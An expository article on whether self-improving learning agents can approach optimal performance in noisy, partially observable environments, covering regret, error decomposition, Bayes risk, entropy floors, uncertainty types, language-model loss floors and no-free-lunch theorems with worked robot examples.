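# Whether a self-improving agent can approach optimal performance in a noisy environment

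## What it means for a self-improving agent to approach optimal performance

A self-improving agent is a program that learns from the results of its own actions and can also change how it learns. Researchers in statistical learning theory and the theory of reinforcement learning, the study of agents that act to gain reward, investigate whether such an agent can come arbitrarily close to the best possible performance in a world that is partly random and only partly visible. The answer depends heavily on what "best possible" means. Many of the most general results come from a small literature on universal agents, which began with AIXI, an idealised and uncomputable agent that Marcus Hutter described in 2000. AIXI treats every computable environment as a possibility.

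### Agents, environments and value

In the standard model, the agent takes an action at each time step, and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. A policy maps each history to an action, or to a probability distribution over actions. An environment maps each history and action to a probability distribution over the next percept. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) uses this general model, which does not require the environment to become stable, repeat itself or let the agent recover from mistakes.

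Suppose a robot faces two doors. In each round, a parcel is behind the left or right door with equal probability. A sensor reports a side and is correct in 80% of rounds. The robot then opens one door, earning 1 if the parcel is there and 0 otherwise. Either way, it learns where the parcel was. The environment is partially observable because the parcel's position is a hidden state and the robot observes only the sensor's reading before it chooses. The sensor's errors make the environment random.

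Now suppose that an installer may have swapped the sensor's wires, which would make its readings right only 20% of the time instead of 80%. The robot now faces ignorance about the wiring as well as randomness in the readings. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) separates the two by writing the agent's prediction as a weighted average over possible environments. The weights represent the agent's uncertainty about which environment it is in, and the probabilities that each environment assigns represent the noise. A robot that gives the two wirings equal weight expects the first reading to be right with 50% probability. After one correct reading, the probability for the next rises to 68%, and after two in a row to 76%. If the wiring is normal, the estimate approaches 80%, but further evidence cannot make any single reading more reliable than that.

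Aslanides and colleagues built harsher test environments. Their agent moves on a grid and senses only whether each of the four adjacent tiles is a wall. It loses 1 point for each step and 10 for bumping into a wall. Each dispenser tile looks like an empty tile but yields 100 points with its own fixed probability θ. An optimal agent walks to the dispenser with the highest θ and stays there, earning an average of 100θ per step, though it gets nothing on many of those steps.

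Rewards arrive without end, so a comparison of policies needs weights. A discount function gives the reward rₜ at step t a weight γₜ, with a finite sum over all time. The value of a policy from a given history is the expected weighted average of the rewards to come:

V = E[γₜrₜ + γₜ₊₁rₜ₊₁ + …] / Γₜ, where Γₜ = γₜ + γₜ₊₁ + …

Dividing by Γₜ keeps values between 0 and 1 at every date. Without it, all values would shrink towards zero and every policy would eventually look optimal. The optimal value V* is the highest that any policy can reach from a given history. The usual discount is geometric, γₜ = γᵗ. With γ = 0.99, the next 460 or so rounds always carry 99% of the remaining weight. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, also allow horizons that lengthen with time, partly on the grounds that people tend to become less short-sighted with age.

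### Three readings of the question

"Approaching optimal performance" can mean that total error goes to zero, that excess error goes to zero, or that regret grows more slowly than time. Excess error is total error minus irreducible error, which is the loss that even the best policy suffers when it has a full description of the environment but sees only what the agent sees. Regret is the total expected reward the agent loses over a period compared with the best policy that has that description from the start.

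The robot cannot approach optimal performance under the first interpretation, because its only information is the sensor reading. No policy can find the parcel more than 80% of the time, so total error stays at 0.2 or above. With a perfect sensor, total error could reach zero.

The robot can satisfy the other two interpretations of approaching optimal performance if it counts how often the reading has been right, follows the reading when that is more than half the time, and otherwise opens the opposite door. Its excess error then tends to zero, and its regret stays below a fixed number however long it runs.

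Yet an agent's excess error can approach zero on average over time without itself converging to zero, as a slight variation on an example by Leike and colleagues shows. Suppose the robot deliberately opens the less promising door in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Each such test lowers expected reward by 0.6, but there are only 20 of them in the first million rounds, so the robot loses 12 rewards out of some 800,000. Regret grows only with the logarithm of time. At every test, however late, the robot's value still falls short of V* by at least 0.6(1 − γ).

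The opposite case can occur if a third door opens onto a stairwell, where the robot falls, breaks, and earns nothing afterward. Every policy then has value 0, so the gap between the robot's value and the optimal value is zero, while regret grows by 0.8 per round. Lattimore and Hutter's criterion compares values from the history the agent has actually produced, and they acknowledge that it counts an agent as optimal once it has entered an inescapable "hell" state.

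| Robot's behaviour | Total error goes to zero? | Gap to V* goes to zero? | Regret grows more slowly than time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns the wiring, then uses the reading | No, it tends to 0.2 | Yes | Yes |
| Also tests the other door in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8, … | No | Only on average | Yes |
| Falls down the stairwell | No, it is 1 | Yes, from its own history | No |

The properties in the last two columns are related. Leike and colleagues proved that when an environment lets the agent recover from any mistake with a loss that fades over time, and the discount function is well behaved, regret grows more slowly than time if the expected gap goes to zero. The robot with its scheduled tests shows that the converse is false.

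### Where the error comes from

Excess error has parts of its own. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, set out the accounting for a program that picks a predictor from a class on the strength of a sample. Write L(f) for the expected loss of predictor f, L̂(f) for its average loss on the sample, L* for the irreducible error, and g for the predictor that the program ends up with. For any f in the class,

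L(g) − L* = [L(g) − L̂(g)] + [L̂(g) − L̂(f)] + [L̂(f) − L(f)] + [L(f) − L*].

The first and third brackets measure the difference between error on the sample and true error. The second is at most the amount by which the program's search missed the best fit to the sample. The last can be made as small as is possible within the class. Excess error is therefore at most a class term, plus twice a data term that bounds both the first and third brackets, plus a computation term.

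That is an upper bound. The gap between the best possible predictor and the one actually found can be split exactly into three steps: from the best possible predictor to the best in the class, from there to the one that does best on the data, and from there to the one found. The robot provides an example. Suppose half the rounds are lit and half are dark, and the robot can tell which. Its reading is right 90% of the time in the light but 30% in the dark. The best policy follows the reading in the light and reverses it in the dark, and errs in 20% of rounds.

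But suppose the robot's program contains only two rules, "always follow" and "always reverse". Following is the better rule, and it errs 40% of the time. After five rounds of experience, the rule that has done better so far is the wrong one with probability 0.32, so choosing it gives an expected error of 46.3%. If the processor has time to check only one of the five records, the expected error rises to 48%. Of those 48 percentage points, 20 come from noise, 20 from the limited class of rules, 6.3 from limited data and 1.7 from limited computation.

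A change of program cannot touch the first 20 points while the sensor and the doors stay as they are. It can remove the second 20, by adding rules that take the light into account. A faster tally removes the 1.7. The data term is more awkward, because rewriting code produces no new rounds. A better program can waste less of the evidence, and an agent that chooses its own actions can seek out more informative evidence, which is something the formula for a fixed sample leaves out. (An agent's "limited data" includes everything it never tried.)

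Lowering one term can raise another. *Stochastic, Distributed and Federated Optimization for Machine Learning* (2017), a thesis on training algorithms, gives the general rule that a larger class lowers the class term but can raise the data term through overfitting. If the robot may choose separate rules for light and dark, with a coin toss to settle ties, it has to make two decisions from five rounds, and the data term rises from 6.3 to 8.3 points. The class term falls by more than that, so with time to check all its records, the robot's total error falls to 28.3%.

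A self-improving agent may change the class of models it searches. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) describes a learner that sorts points on a line into two classes by the sign of a polynomial. It can switch its fitting method, which changes how it searches a given class of polynomials, or raise the polynomial's degree, which enlarges that class. Polynomials of degree d can reproduce any labelling of d + 1 points. If the learner raises the degree whenever that seems useful given the available evidence, with no cap, its capacity can grow without limit through steps that each seemed an improvement.

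### A program that rewrites itself is still one policy

A self-modification is a change the agent makes to its own program, including its model class, its learning rule or its test for accepting further changes. Wang and colleagues sort such changes along five axes: the learning algorithm, the representation, the architecture, the computing substrate, and the "metacognitive" part that selects and approves changes.

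*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives a formal model of self-modification. Each action has two components, an ordinary action on the world and the name of the policy that will choose the next action. The model uses names because there are always more policies over a set of actions than the set can contain. An agent that names its current policy leaves itself unchanged. The Gödel machine, a design that rewrites its code only after proving the rewrite beneficial, fits the model. Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification. For example, Q-learning, a standard method that keeps revising its estimates of how good each action is, follows one fixed policy throughout because the revisions are a function of the history.

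The same reasoning applies to an agent that rewrites itself, if we consider only its actions and percepts. To find its next action after any history, we can start with the original program p₁, which produces the first action and its successor p₂. Given the first percept, p₂ produces p₃, and the process continues to the end of the history. The program running at that point gives the next action. This procedure assigns an action to every history, which is the definition of a policy.

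If the programs are randomized, several chains of rewrites may be consistent with the same outward history. The recipe then averages over them, weighting each by its probability given that history. The environment's probabilities are the same for every chain, so they cancel out of the weights, and the averaged rule is a single policy that works in any environment. Wang and colleagues similarly say that a learner that switches between update rules still defines "a single history-dependent learning procedure".

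Calculations of an agent's performance must use the program it is running at each step, as *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) also requires. An agent that predicts its future as though it would always run p₁ predicts incorrectly, and Everitt and colleagues show that such an agent is indifferent to rewrites of its program that ruin its performance.

Any theorem about all policies also holds for self-rewriting programs. For example, Lattimore and Hutter show that for any computable policy, there is an environment with two actions that returns reward 1 when the action differs from the one the policy would take, and 0 otherwise. The environment is computable because the policy is. The policy earns nothing there, though a value of 1 is always available. A program that rewrites itself also earns nothing, since the environment's rule can simulate the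 rewrites.

Theorems about one particular policy do not carry over to an agent that can change its policy. For example, a proof that some exploring agent converges to optimal behaviour does not cover a program that begins as that agent and then edits itself. Everitt and colleagues point out that exploration usually lowers expected utility by the agent's own estimate, so an agent that foresees the effects of its edits may edit itself to stop exploring.

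### What the view from outside omits

A policy in this sense is a function, regardless of how long it takes to compute. Two programs that always act alike are the same policy, even if one needs a second per step and the other a century. A rewrite that only saves time therefore leaves the policy unchanged, though such rewrites may be the most useful ones for a real machine. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, see this as the serious weakness of one otherwise promising successor to AIXI, because it is unclear what recursive self-improvement would mean for an agent with unlimited computation.

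One can partly repair the omission by tying the loop to a clock and treating a program that is still calculating when the round ends as having taken the action "do nothing". The program is then one policy again, but a given machine can run only some of the policies that exist. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh et al., 2025) proves a corresponding limit on memory, showing that the size of an agent's internal state bounds its capacity and that some sequences of inputs and outputs exceed that capacity. The best policy a given machine can run may therefore achieve less than V*.

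A second gap is that the environment can physically change a real agent. Wyeth and Hutter describe AIXI's policy as "fixed and not overwritten by anything that happens in the environment", but *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that real machines can be spied on, manipulated and damaged. Lewandowski and colleagues model an agent as a region inside a larger computation, such as a pattern of cells in Conway's Game of Life. They prove that the agent can still be treated as a policy with memory, acting on a partially observable environment, provided that the outside affects the region only through its inputs. A robot that buys a better sensor by an ordinary action meets this condition, because the environment's rule can include both the purchase and the sharper readings. A power surge that scrambles the robot's memory violates it, because the surge changes the region without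 passing through its inputs.

The third gap arises when the environment can read the agent's code. Everitt and colleagues assume that percepts cannot depend on self-modifications. Without this assumption, an inspector might reward robots for having short programs, so two robots that open the same doors could earn different rewards. Value would then no longer depend only on the agent's outward policy. The model can cover this case if the program text is treated as part of the action, but the action set then becomes as large as the set of programs. Lattimore and Hutter's hostile environment doesn't raise this problem, because it is a fixed rule that happens to oppose one policy and does not inspect the agent's code.

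Other agents make this harder. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) considers an AIXI whose environment contains a second AIXI. That environment is outside the class the first agent considers possible, so guarantees that assume the true environment is in the class do not apply. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the related problem that an agent has no room for an exact model of a world that contains it, because the model would have to include the whole agent.

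## The error that no agent can remove

The claim that excess error goes to zero is clear only if irreducible error is clearly defined. For the robot with two doors, the irreducible error was the sensor's error rate of 20%. In general, calculating it requires the true probabilities and a loss function, which assigns a number to each mistake.

### The best guesser and the best forecaster

In classification, a predictor sees some input x, names a label y, and loses 1 if the label is wrong. Suppose it knows p(y|x), the true probability of each label given what it sees. Naming y then costs 1 − p(y|x) on average, so the best choice is the most probable label. Averaging the cost of that choice over all inputs gives the Bayes risk:

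R* = E[1 − maxᵧ p(y|x)]

No predictor that sees only x can do better, whatever its program. It must predict a label at each x, and choosing at random only averages the labels' error rates, which can't give a rate below the lowest of them.

A coin that lands heads with probability 0.7 has a Bayes risk of 0.3, which a guesser achieves by calling heads every time. A guesser who instead calls heads on a random 70% of tosses, to match the coin, errs 42% of the time.

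A forecaster gives a probability q(y) to each outcome instead of naming one. The usual penalty is the log loss, −ln q(y), where y is the outcome that occurs. Its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. A confident forecast costs little when it is right and a great deal when it is wrong. If the true probabilities are p, the expected loss is −Σ p(y) ln q(y), and adding and subtracting Σ p(y) ln p(y) splits it in two:

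−Σ p(y) ln q(y) = −Σ p(y) ln p(y) + Σ p(y) ln [p(y)/q(y)] = H(p) + D(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy, which depends only on the true probabilities. D(p‖q) is the relative entropy, which measures how far the forecast is from the truth. It is never negative, because ln z ≤ z − 1 implies that −D ≤ Σ p(y)[q(y)/p(y) − 1] ≤ 0, and it is zero only when q and p are the same. The best forecast therefore matches the true probabilities and has error H(p), and D is exactly the excess error of any other forecast.

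For the coin, H = −0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3, or about 0.611 nats per toss. A forecaster who gives heads a probability of 0.5 has an expected log loss of 0.693, an excess of 0.082, and one who gives it 0.9 has a loss of 0.765, an excess of 0.154. If the overconfident forecaster instead had to call each toss, it would always call heads and be wrong 30% of the time. That is the lowest achievable error rate, so the same beliefs can produce excess error under one loss function and none under another.

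When the forecaster sees an input x before predicting y, the minimum expected loss becomes the conditional entropy H(Y|X), which is the entropy of p(y|x) averaged over x. In a sequence, the input is all the previous symbols. If the process is stationary, meaning its statistics do not change over time, the conditional entropy of the next symbol cannot rise as the history grows, because knowing more of the past never increases entropy on average. It therefore converges to a limit called the entropy rate, which is the lowest long-run loss per symbol any forecaster can achieve.

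Suppose a machine prints heads or tails and repeats its previous result with probability 0.9. Half its results are heads, so a forecaster who ignores the order pays 0.693 nats per symbol. One who looks at the last result pays 0.325, and that is the entropy rate, since earlier results add nothing. The binary digits of π are a more extreme case. They pass the standard statistical tests for randomness, but a forecaster who knows the rule pays nothing at all. Looking random is thus poor evidence of a floor. (Bayesian learners that start without knowing p can, under suitable assumptions, drive D to zero.)

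### Noise in outcomes and noise in sensing

The noise in a coin toss is in the outcome, so even with a record of a thousand earlier tosses of the biased coin, the best guesser is wrong about the next one 30% of the time. The robot's noise is in its sensor, which sometimes misreports which door the parcel is already behind. When the robot gets only one reading per round and the parcel moves between rounds, the two kinds of noise have the same effect. If the robot can take more readings before the parcel moves, it can reduce its error, while the coin guesser's error stays at 30%.

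Suppose the parcel stays where it is, so that its position is a fixed hidden bit, and the robot takes several readings, each wrong 20% of the time independently of the others. A majority vote over three readings fails if exactly two are wrong or all three are:

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

The error is 10.4% with three readings, about 5.8% with five and 3.3% with seven. For any odd number n of readings, it is at most 0.8ⁿ, so a robot that can take unlimited readings without penalty can bring its error arbitrarily close to zero.

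This holds only if the errors are independent. If they come from a smudge that stays on the lens for the whole episode, every reading repeats the first, and the robot is still wrong 20% of the time after a thousand readings. To do better, it has to wipe the lens or use another instrument.

The floor therefore depends on what the agent can observe and do, as well as on the rest of the environment. Extra observations cannot raise it, because a policy that knows the true probabilities can ignore them. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on measuring uncertainty in classifiers, describes adding newly measured features to the input x as reformulating the problem.

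If the robot whose readings are right 90% of the time in the light and 30% in the dark can't tell light from dark, its best policy is to follow every reading, and its irreducible error is 40%. Adding a light meter halves the irreducible error to 20%. The other 20 points become excess error, which remains until the robot's program uses the meter. The robot also has more to learn, because it now needs separate rules for light and dark. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) illustrates the same tradeoff with two classes of points that overlap when plotted by one feature. Adding a second feature separates them but leaves more empty space, where the learner has no examples to guide it.

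Better instruments also make progress harder to measure. Suppose a robot errs in 20% of rounds, which is also its floor, and someone replaces its sensor with one that is wrong 4% of the time, lowering the floor to 4%. If the robot now errs in 5% of rounds, its total error has fallen by three quarters, but its excess error has risen from zero to one percentage point. If the robot could have bought the sensor itself, the purchase was already an option in the original problem, and the best policy's value accounts for it.

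### Acting on a belief

An agent that cannot see the state of its environment can keep a belief state, which is a probability distribution over the possible states given the history so far. After taking action a and observing o, an agent that knows the environment's probabilities updates its belief b by

b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′, a) Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum updates the old belief to account for how the action may have changed the state. The factor in front then gives more weight to states that make the observation likely. In a partially observable Markov decision process, where the next state depends only on the present state and the action, the belief state contains all the information in the history that is relevant to future rewards, so an optimal policy can choose actions from the belief alone.

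Suppose the parcel stays put until the robot opens a door, opening the correct door gives a reward of 1, and each reading subtracts 0.05 from the reward. The robot starts with a 50% belief in each side, and each reading multiplies the odds in favour of the reported side by four. Its belief therefore depends only on the lead, which is how many more readings favour one side than the other. A lead of one gives a belief of 80%, a lead of two 94.1% and a lead of three 98.5%. The robot must still decide how large a lead to wait for before opening a door.

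If the robot opens at a lead of one, its average reward is 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.75. Waiting for a lead of two takes 2.94 readings on average and raises the reward to 0.794. Waiting for three takes 4.85 readings and lowers it to 0.742, so two is best. This policy also beats a fixed vote over three readings, which takes slightly more readings on average and finds the parcel only 89.6% of the time. The adaptive robot stops after two readings if they agree and takes more if they don't.

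A robot that could see through the doors would open the right one at once and earn 1. The best policy with the noisy sensor earns 0.206 less, and no amount of learning can close that gap. Irreducible error is defined by the best policy that has the agent's own observations, because every agent with this sensor would appear to fail forever if it were compared with the robot that sees through doors. An agent that must also learn how reliable its sensor is loses more reward while it learns.

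### Deterministic worlds that look random

Even in a deterministic world, an agent with limited sensors can face error it cannot remove. Suppose the world's state is a number between 0 and 1, and at each step the number is doubled and its whole-number part dropped. In binary, this removes the first digit after the point and shifts the rest one place left. A sensor reports only whether the number is in the lower or upper half of the interval, which is its first binary digit. If the starting number is equally likely to lie anywhere in the interval, the reports are statistically identical to tosses of a fair coin. The best predictor of the next report is therefore wrong half the time, and the entropy rate is ln 2, or 0.693 nats per step.

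An agent that reads the number once to 20 binary digits, a precision of about one part in a million, can predict which half of its range the number will be in for the next 19 steps, but has no information about the step after that. Each extra digit extends the prediction by one step, so a thousandfold gain in precision adds about ten steps. This rapid growth of small errors characterizes chaotic systems, and it makes the finite precision of a measurement act like noise.

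If the agent takes a fresh 20-digit reading at every step, it can always name the next half correctly, so the finer instrument removes the error floor for that question. Forecasting the whole of the next reading still incurs a loss of at least 0.693 nats, because the last digit is new each time.

### Whether the noise is in the world

A real coin is a similar case. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) observes that anyone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the toss better than chance. The coin's uncertainty would then count as what statisticians call "epistemic" (due to lack of knowledge) rather than "aleatoric" (due to chance). The paper concludes that the distinction is unambiguous only within a model of analysis.

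Much of this debate responds to Hüllermeier and Waegeman's 2019 survey, *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. The two kinds of uncertainty are commonly distinguished by whether more data can reduce them, as it can for epistemic uncertainty but not for aleatoric. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) objects that reducibility depends heavily on what one counts as knowledge, and compares the dispute to that between frequentist and Bayesian statisticians.

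Physics gives the best argument that some noise is really in the world. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) accepts that a richer model can often explain what a simpler one treats as noise, but distinguishes this from irreducible randomness built into a fundamental theory. Radioactive decay is the standard example. In ordinary quantum mechanics, no further fact about a nucleus would let an observer predict when it will decay, so a better detector does not help.

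Some of the disagreement is about vocabulary. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review for physicists, notes that machine-learning researchers usually use "model" to mean the trained predictor or the class it came from. They often know little about the process that generated their data, so for them epistemic uncertainty tends to mean uncertainty about the predictor's parameters. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for too many concepts, and proposes a decision-theoretic account instead. The coin supports the general point, since its floor is 0.3 for a guesser and 0.611 for a forecaster.

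*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* defines aleatoric uncertainty as what neither more data nor better optimisation can lower, "given the model class". If the robot has a light meter but its program contains only "always follow" and "always reverse", its entire 40% error is irreducible by this definition, even though adding rules about the light would halve it. *JUCAL* instead uses the uncertainty that would remain for someone with perfect knowledge of p(y|x), which is 20% whatever rules the program contains. An agent that can rewrite itself needs the second definition, because under the first the irreducible error changes when the agent changes its model class. The second still depends on x, but x depends on the agent's sensors and actions, which rewriting the program doesn't change.

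*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) disputes the other half of the common criterion, the idea that enough data will remove epistemic uncertainty. It argues that whether an uncertainty can be reduced depends on how the data are acquired. Suppose again that an installer may have swapped the robot's wires, but that the robot now never learns where the parcel was. The parcel is equally likely to be on either side, so the sensor reports "left" half the time under both wirings. After a million readings, the robot still gives each wiring a probability of 50%. One trial with a parcel in a known place would raise the probability of one wiring to 80%, and looking at the wires would show whether they were swapped. The paper calls such uncertainty "mechanism-reducible", because the agent can remove it only by changing where its data come from.

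An agent that knew the wiring would err 20% of the time, while the robot, which doesn't know it, errs 50% of the time, so 30 percentage points of its error are excess. This case complicates the idea of excess error, because learning could remove the excess in principle, but the robot's current stream of readings never will. If the robot's program responds to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more of the same data, as the paper says active-learning systems do, the robot will take readings forever.

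### Estimating the floor

Outside of examples like these, nobody knows the true probabilities, so an observed error rate alone does not show how much of the error is noise and how much is failure to learn. One way to measure the noise is to use repeated inputs. If the same input occurs twice with independently drawn labels, and the best guess for that input errs with probability r, the two labels disagree with probability 2r(1 − r). The rate of disagreement across enough repeated inputs therefore reveals the error floor, even without a good predictor.

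Exact repetitions are rare in most data. In 1967 Thomas Cover and Peter Hart showed what near repetitions can reveal. Their nearest-neighbour rule gives each new point the label of the closest point in the sample. As the sample grows without limit, the neighbour comes so close that, under mild conditions, its label behaves like a second draw from the same input. The rule's error at each point approaches 2r(1 − r). Averaging over points, and using the fact that the mean of r² is at least the square of the mean, gives the following for two classes:

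R* ≤ R ≤ 2R*(1 − R*)

Here R is the limiting error of the nearest-neighbour rule. Solving the right-hand inequality for R* gives a lower bound on the Bayes risk, R* ≥ [1 − √(1 − 2R)]/2. If the rule errs 32% of the time, the Bayes risk can be as low as 20%, which happens when labels are wrong 20% of the time for every input, or as high as 32%, which happens when labels are a coin toss for 64% of inputs and certain for the rest.

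The guarantee holds only as the sample size approaches infinity. On a fine checkerboard, position determines colour exactly, so the Bayes risk is zero. But if the sample is so sparse that the nearest known point usually lies several squares away, the rule will be wrong about half the time. Putting R = 0.5 into the formula then gives a false lower limit of 50%. Inputs with many features create the same problem, because even large samples leave most points without a close neighbour.

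For language, the quantity to estimate is the entropy of the next symbol given the preceding text. Claude Shannon tried this in 1951 by having people guess successive letters of English, and his bounds were about 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. Researchers now extrapolate from language models, programs that predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). They train models of different sizes, fit a curve to the losses, and take the constant term as the loss that would remain at infinite scale. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted the best-known curve in 2022:

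L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

N is the number of model parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third shrinks as the data grow, leaving E, which they estimated at 1.69 nats per token.

Estimates of such constants are sensitive to small measurement errors because they extrapolate beyond the measured range. Suppose models of sizes 1, 10 and 100 have losses of 3.0, 2.5 and 2.2. The improvement falls from 0.5 to 0.3, a ratio of 0.6. If that ratio holds for every further tenfold increase, the remaining improvements add up to 0.45, and the loss approaches a floor of 1.75. If the last loss were 2.18 instead, the estimated floor would be 1.61, and if it were 2.22, the floor would be 1.86. A change of 0.02 in one measurement, or about 1%, therefore moves the estimated floor by 0.11 to 0.14.

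DeepMind's estimate was also revised. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed much of the data from the original paper's graphs, refitted the same formula, and obtained 1.82 instead of 1.69. The difference of 0.13 is small relative to the total loss, but it is about half of the possible improvement that remained, because the original formula puts Chinchilla, DeepMind's main model in that work, only about 0.25 above the floor.

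Even a perfect fit would not show that E is the entropy of the text. E applies to one family of models trained with one method, and it includes any error in that family that neither larger models nor more data would remove. For example, if the models can use only the last few thousand tokens, E includes the extra loss from lacking the earlier text. A better design could achieve a loss below E. The log-loss identity provides a more dependable upper limit on the entropy, but no lower limit. Expected loss is entropy plus a quantity that cannot be negative, so any model's loss on fresh text is at least the entropy, apart from sampling error. This fails if the text has leaked into the model's training data, since the model can then reproduce it.

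The newest measurements provide upper limits of this kind. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, reports that losses on a held-out part of the company's own code fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 to about 0.76 for a 2026 model. These figures are log-perplexities. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that log-perplexity is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability given to each next token, so the unit is nats per token. OpenAI does not expect a loss of zero, does not know the inherent entropy of the data, and expects apparent progress to slow as models near it. So far the decline has sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Cotra and Denain fitted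 two straight lines, which have no floor. The second would take the loss from 0.76 to zero in just under five years, so the decline must slow before then if the code has any entropy. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the held-out set is small and that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens, which would alter the loss per token without any change in skill. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base, which divides text the way OpenAI's models now do, scored 0.819 on the same code. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes a curve for Anthropic's models that also falls over time. The steeper recent decline gives no sign that a floor is near, but it cannot show where the floor is.

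## What learning cannot guarantee without assumptions

An agent may never reduce its error to the irreducible minimum, because it must also act in new situations, where its past results do not logically determine the right action. David Hume raised this problem of induction in the eighteenth century. In the 1990s David Wolpert and others gave it a mathematical form in the no-free-lunch theorems, which concern learners that assume nothing about the world.

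### Counting every possible world

Suppose each of the robot's rounds takes place in one of four conditions, with the light on or off and the floor wet or dry. In each condition its sensor is either always right or always wrong, so the robot should either follow the reading (F) or reverse it (R). There is no noise, so the irreducible error is zero. There are 2⁴ = 16 possible worlds, one for each way of assigning F or R to the four conditions.

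The robot has encountered both conditions with the light on, and following was right in both. Four of the 16 worlds fit this experience. The table shows what share of the two dark conditions each possible prediction gets wrong.

| True rules in the dark | Predict F, F | Predict F, R | Predict R, F | Predict R, R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F, F | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| F, R | ½ | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| R, F | ½ | 1 | 0 | ½ |
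| R, R | 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Average | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

The other 12 worlds fall into three groups of four, based on what the robot would have seen with the light on. Each group produces the same table, so averaged over all 16 worlds, every learner is wrong in half of the unseen conditions, whether it continues the pattern, expects the opposite or tosses a coin.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the general count of labelings that fit a learner's data. If there are n inputs and k possible labels, and the learner has seen the labels of m inputs, then kⁿ⁻ᵐ labelings fit. Exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of these assign any given label to any given unseen input, so whatever label the learner predicts is wrong in a fraction 1 − 1/k of them, or half when there are two labels.

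Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, concluded that for any two learners there are "as many" worlds in which the first does better as worlds in which the second does. His count weights each world by how much better the winning learner does. The theorem also covers noisy labels and learners that randomise.

Learning the answer after each guess does not change the average number of mistakes across all possible histories. In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) imagine someone guessing each morning for three days whether breakfast will be tasty. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible rules for turning past breakfasts into guesses. Each rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in three histories, and three mistakes in one history.

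Wolpert counts errors only on inputs outside the sample. If we count errors over all four conditions, a robot that remembers what it has seen errs a quarter of the time on average, and one that forgets errs half the time, so memory helps when conditions recur. The loss function also matters. Averaged over the worlds, an unseen condition is like a fair coin toss, so under the log loss a forecaster who gives F a probability of ½ beats a more confident one.

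The theorem also applies to methods for choosing between learners. In cross-validation, a scientist fits several candidate learners to part of the data, tests them on the rest, and keeps the one that does best. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) compares this scientist with one who keeps the candidate that does worst. Each scientist follows a fixed rule for turning data into predictions, so each counts as a learner, and the two perform equally well on a uniform average over possible worlds. *No Free Lunch for Cross-Validation* (Zhu and Rohwer, 1996) supports this point with numerical examples.

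### Searching for the best option

An agent that improves itself also has to search, for instance for a good setting of its own parameters. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a parallel theorem for this task. A search method here is a rule that takes the points tried so far, with their values, and picks a new point to try. Let f be the unknown function from points to values, and let d be the sequence of values that method a finds in m tries. Then the sum over all functions

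Σ_f P(d | f, m, a)

is the same for every method a. The reason is again a count. If there are N points and k possible values, every sequence of m values arises from exactly kᴺ⁻ᵐ functions, because the m points that the method visits have those values and the rest can have any.

Suppose the robot's sensor has three settings, and each either works or doesn't. That gives eight possible functions from settings to outcomes. A robot that tries two settings finds a working one in six of the eight, however it chooses them, even if it uses the first result to choose the second. The same goes for larger searches. If the goal is to find the highest value, a method that moves towards higher values does no better, averaged over all functions, than one that moves towards lower ones.

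The count ignores computing time and assumes that no method tries a point twice, so the theorem leaves out the real gain from a rewrite that makes a search faster or stops it from repeating itself. Otherwise, a method's performance is its result on each function times the probability of meeting that function, summed over all functions. Wolpert and Macready describe this as a measure of how well the method is "aligned" with the problems it faces. Decades of work on the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a list of cities) have presumably produced methods aligned with the maps people care about.

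### A bad target for every learner

The theorems so far rely on a uniform average over worlds, but a version in the 2014 textbook *Understanding Machine Learning*, by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David, does not. For any learner that predicts one of two labels, any sample size m, and any domain with at least 2m inputs, there is a distribution over inputs and a noiseless labeling such that, with probability at least 1/7, the learner's predictor errs on at least 1/8 of new inputs.

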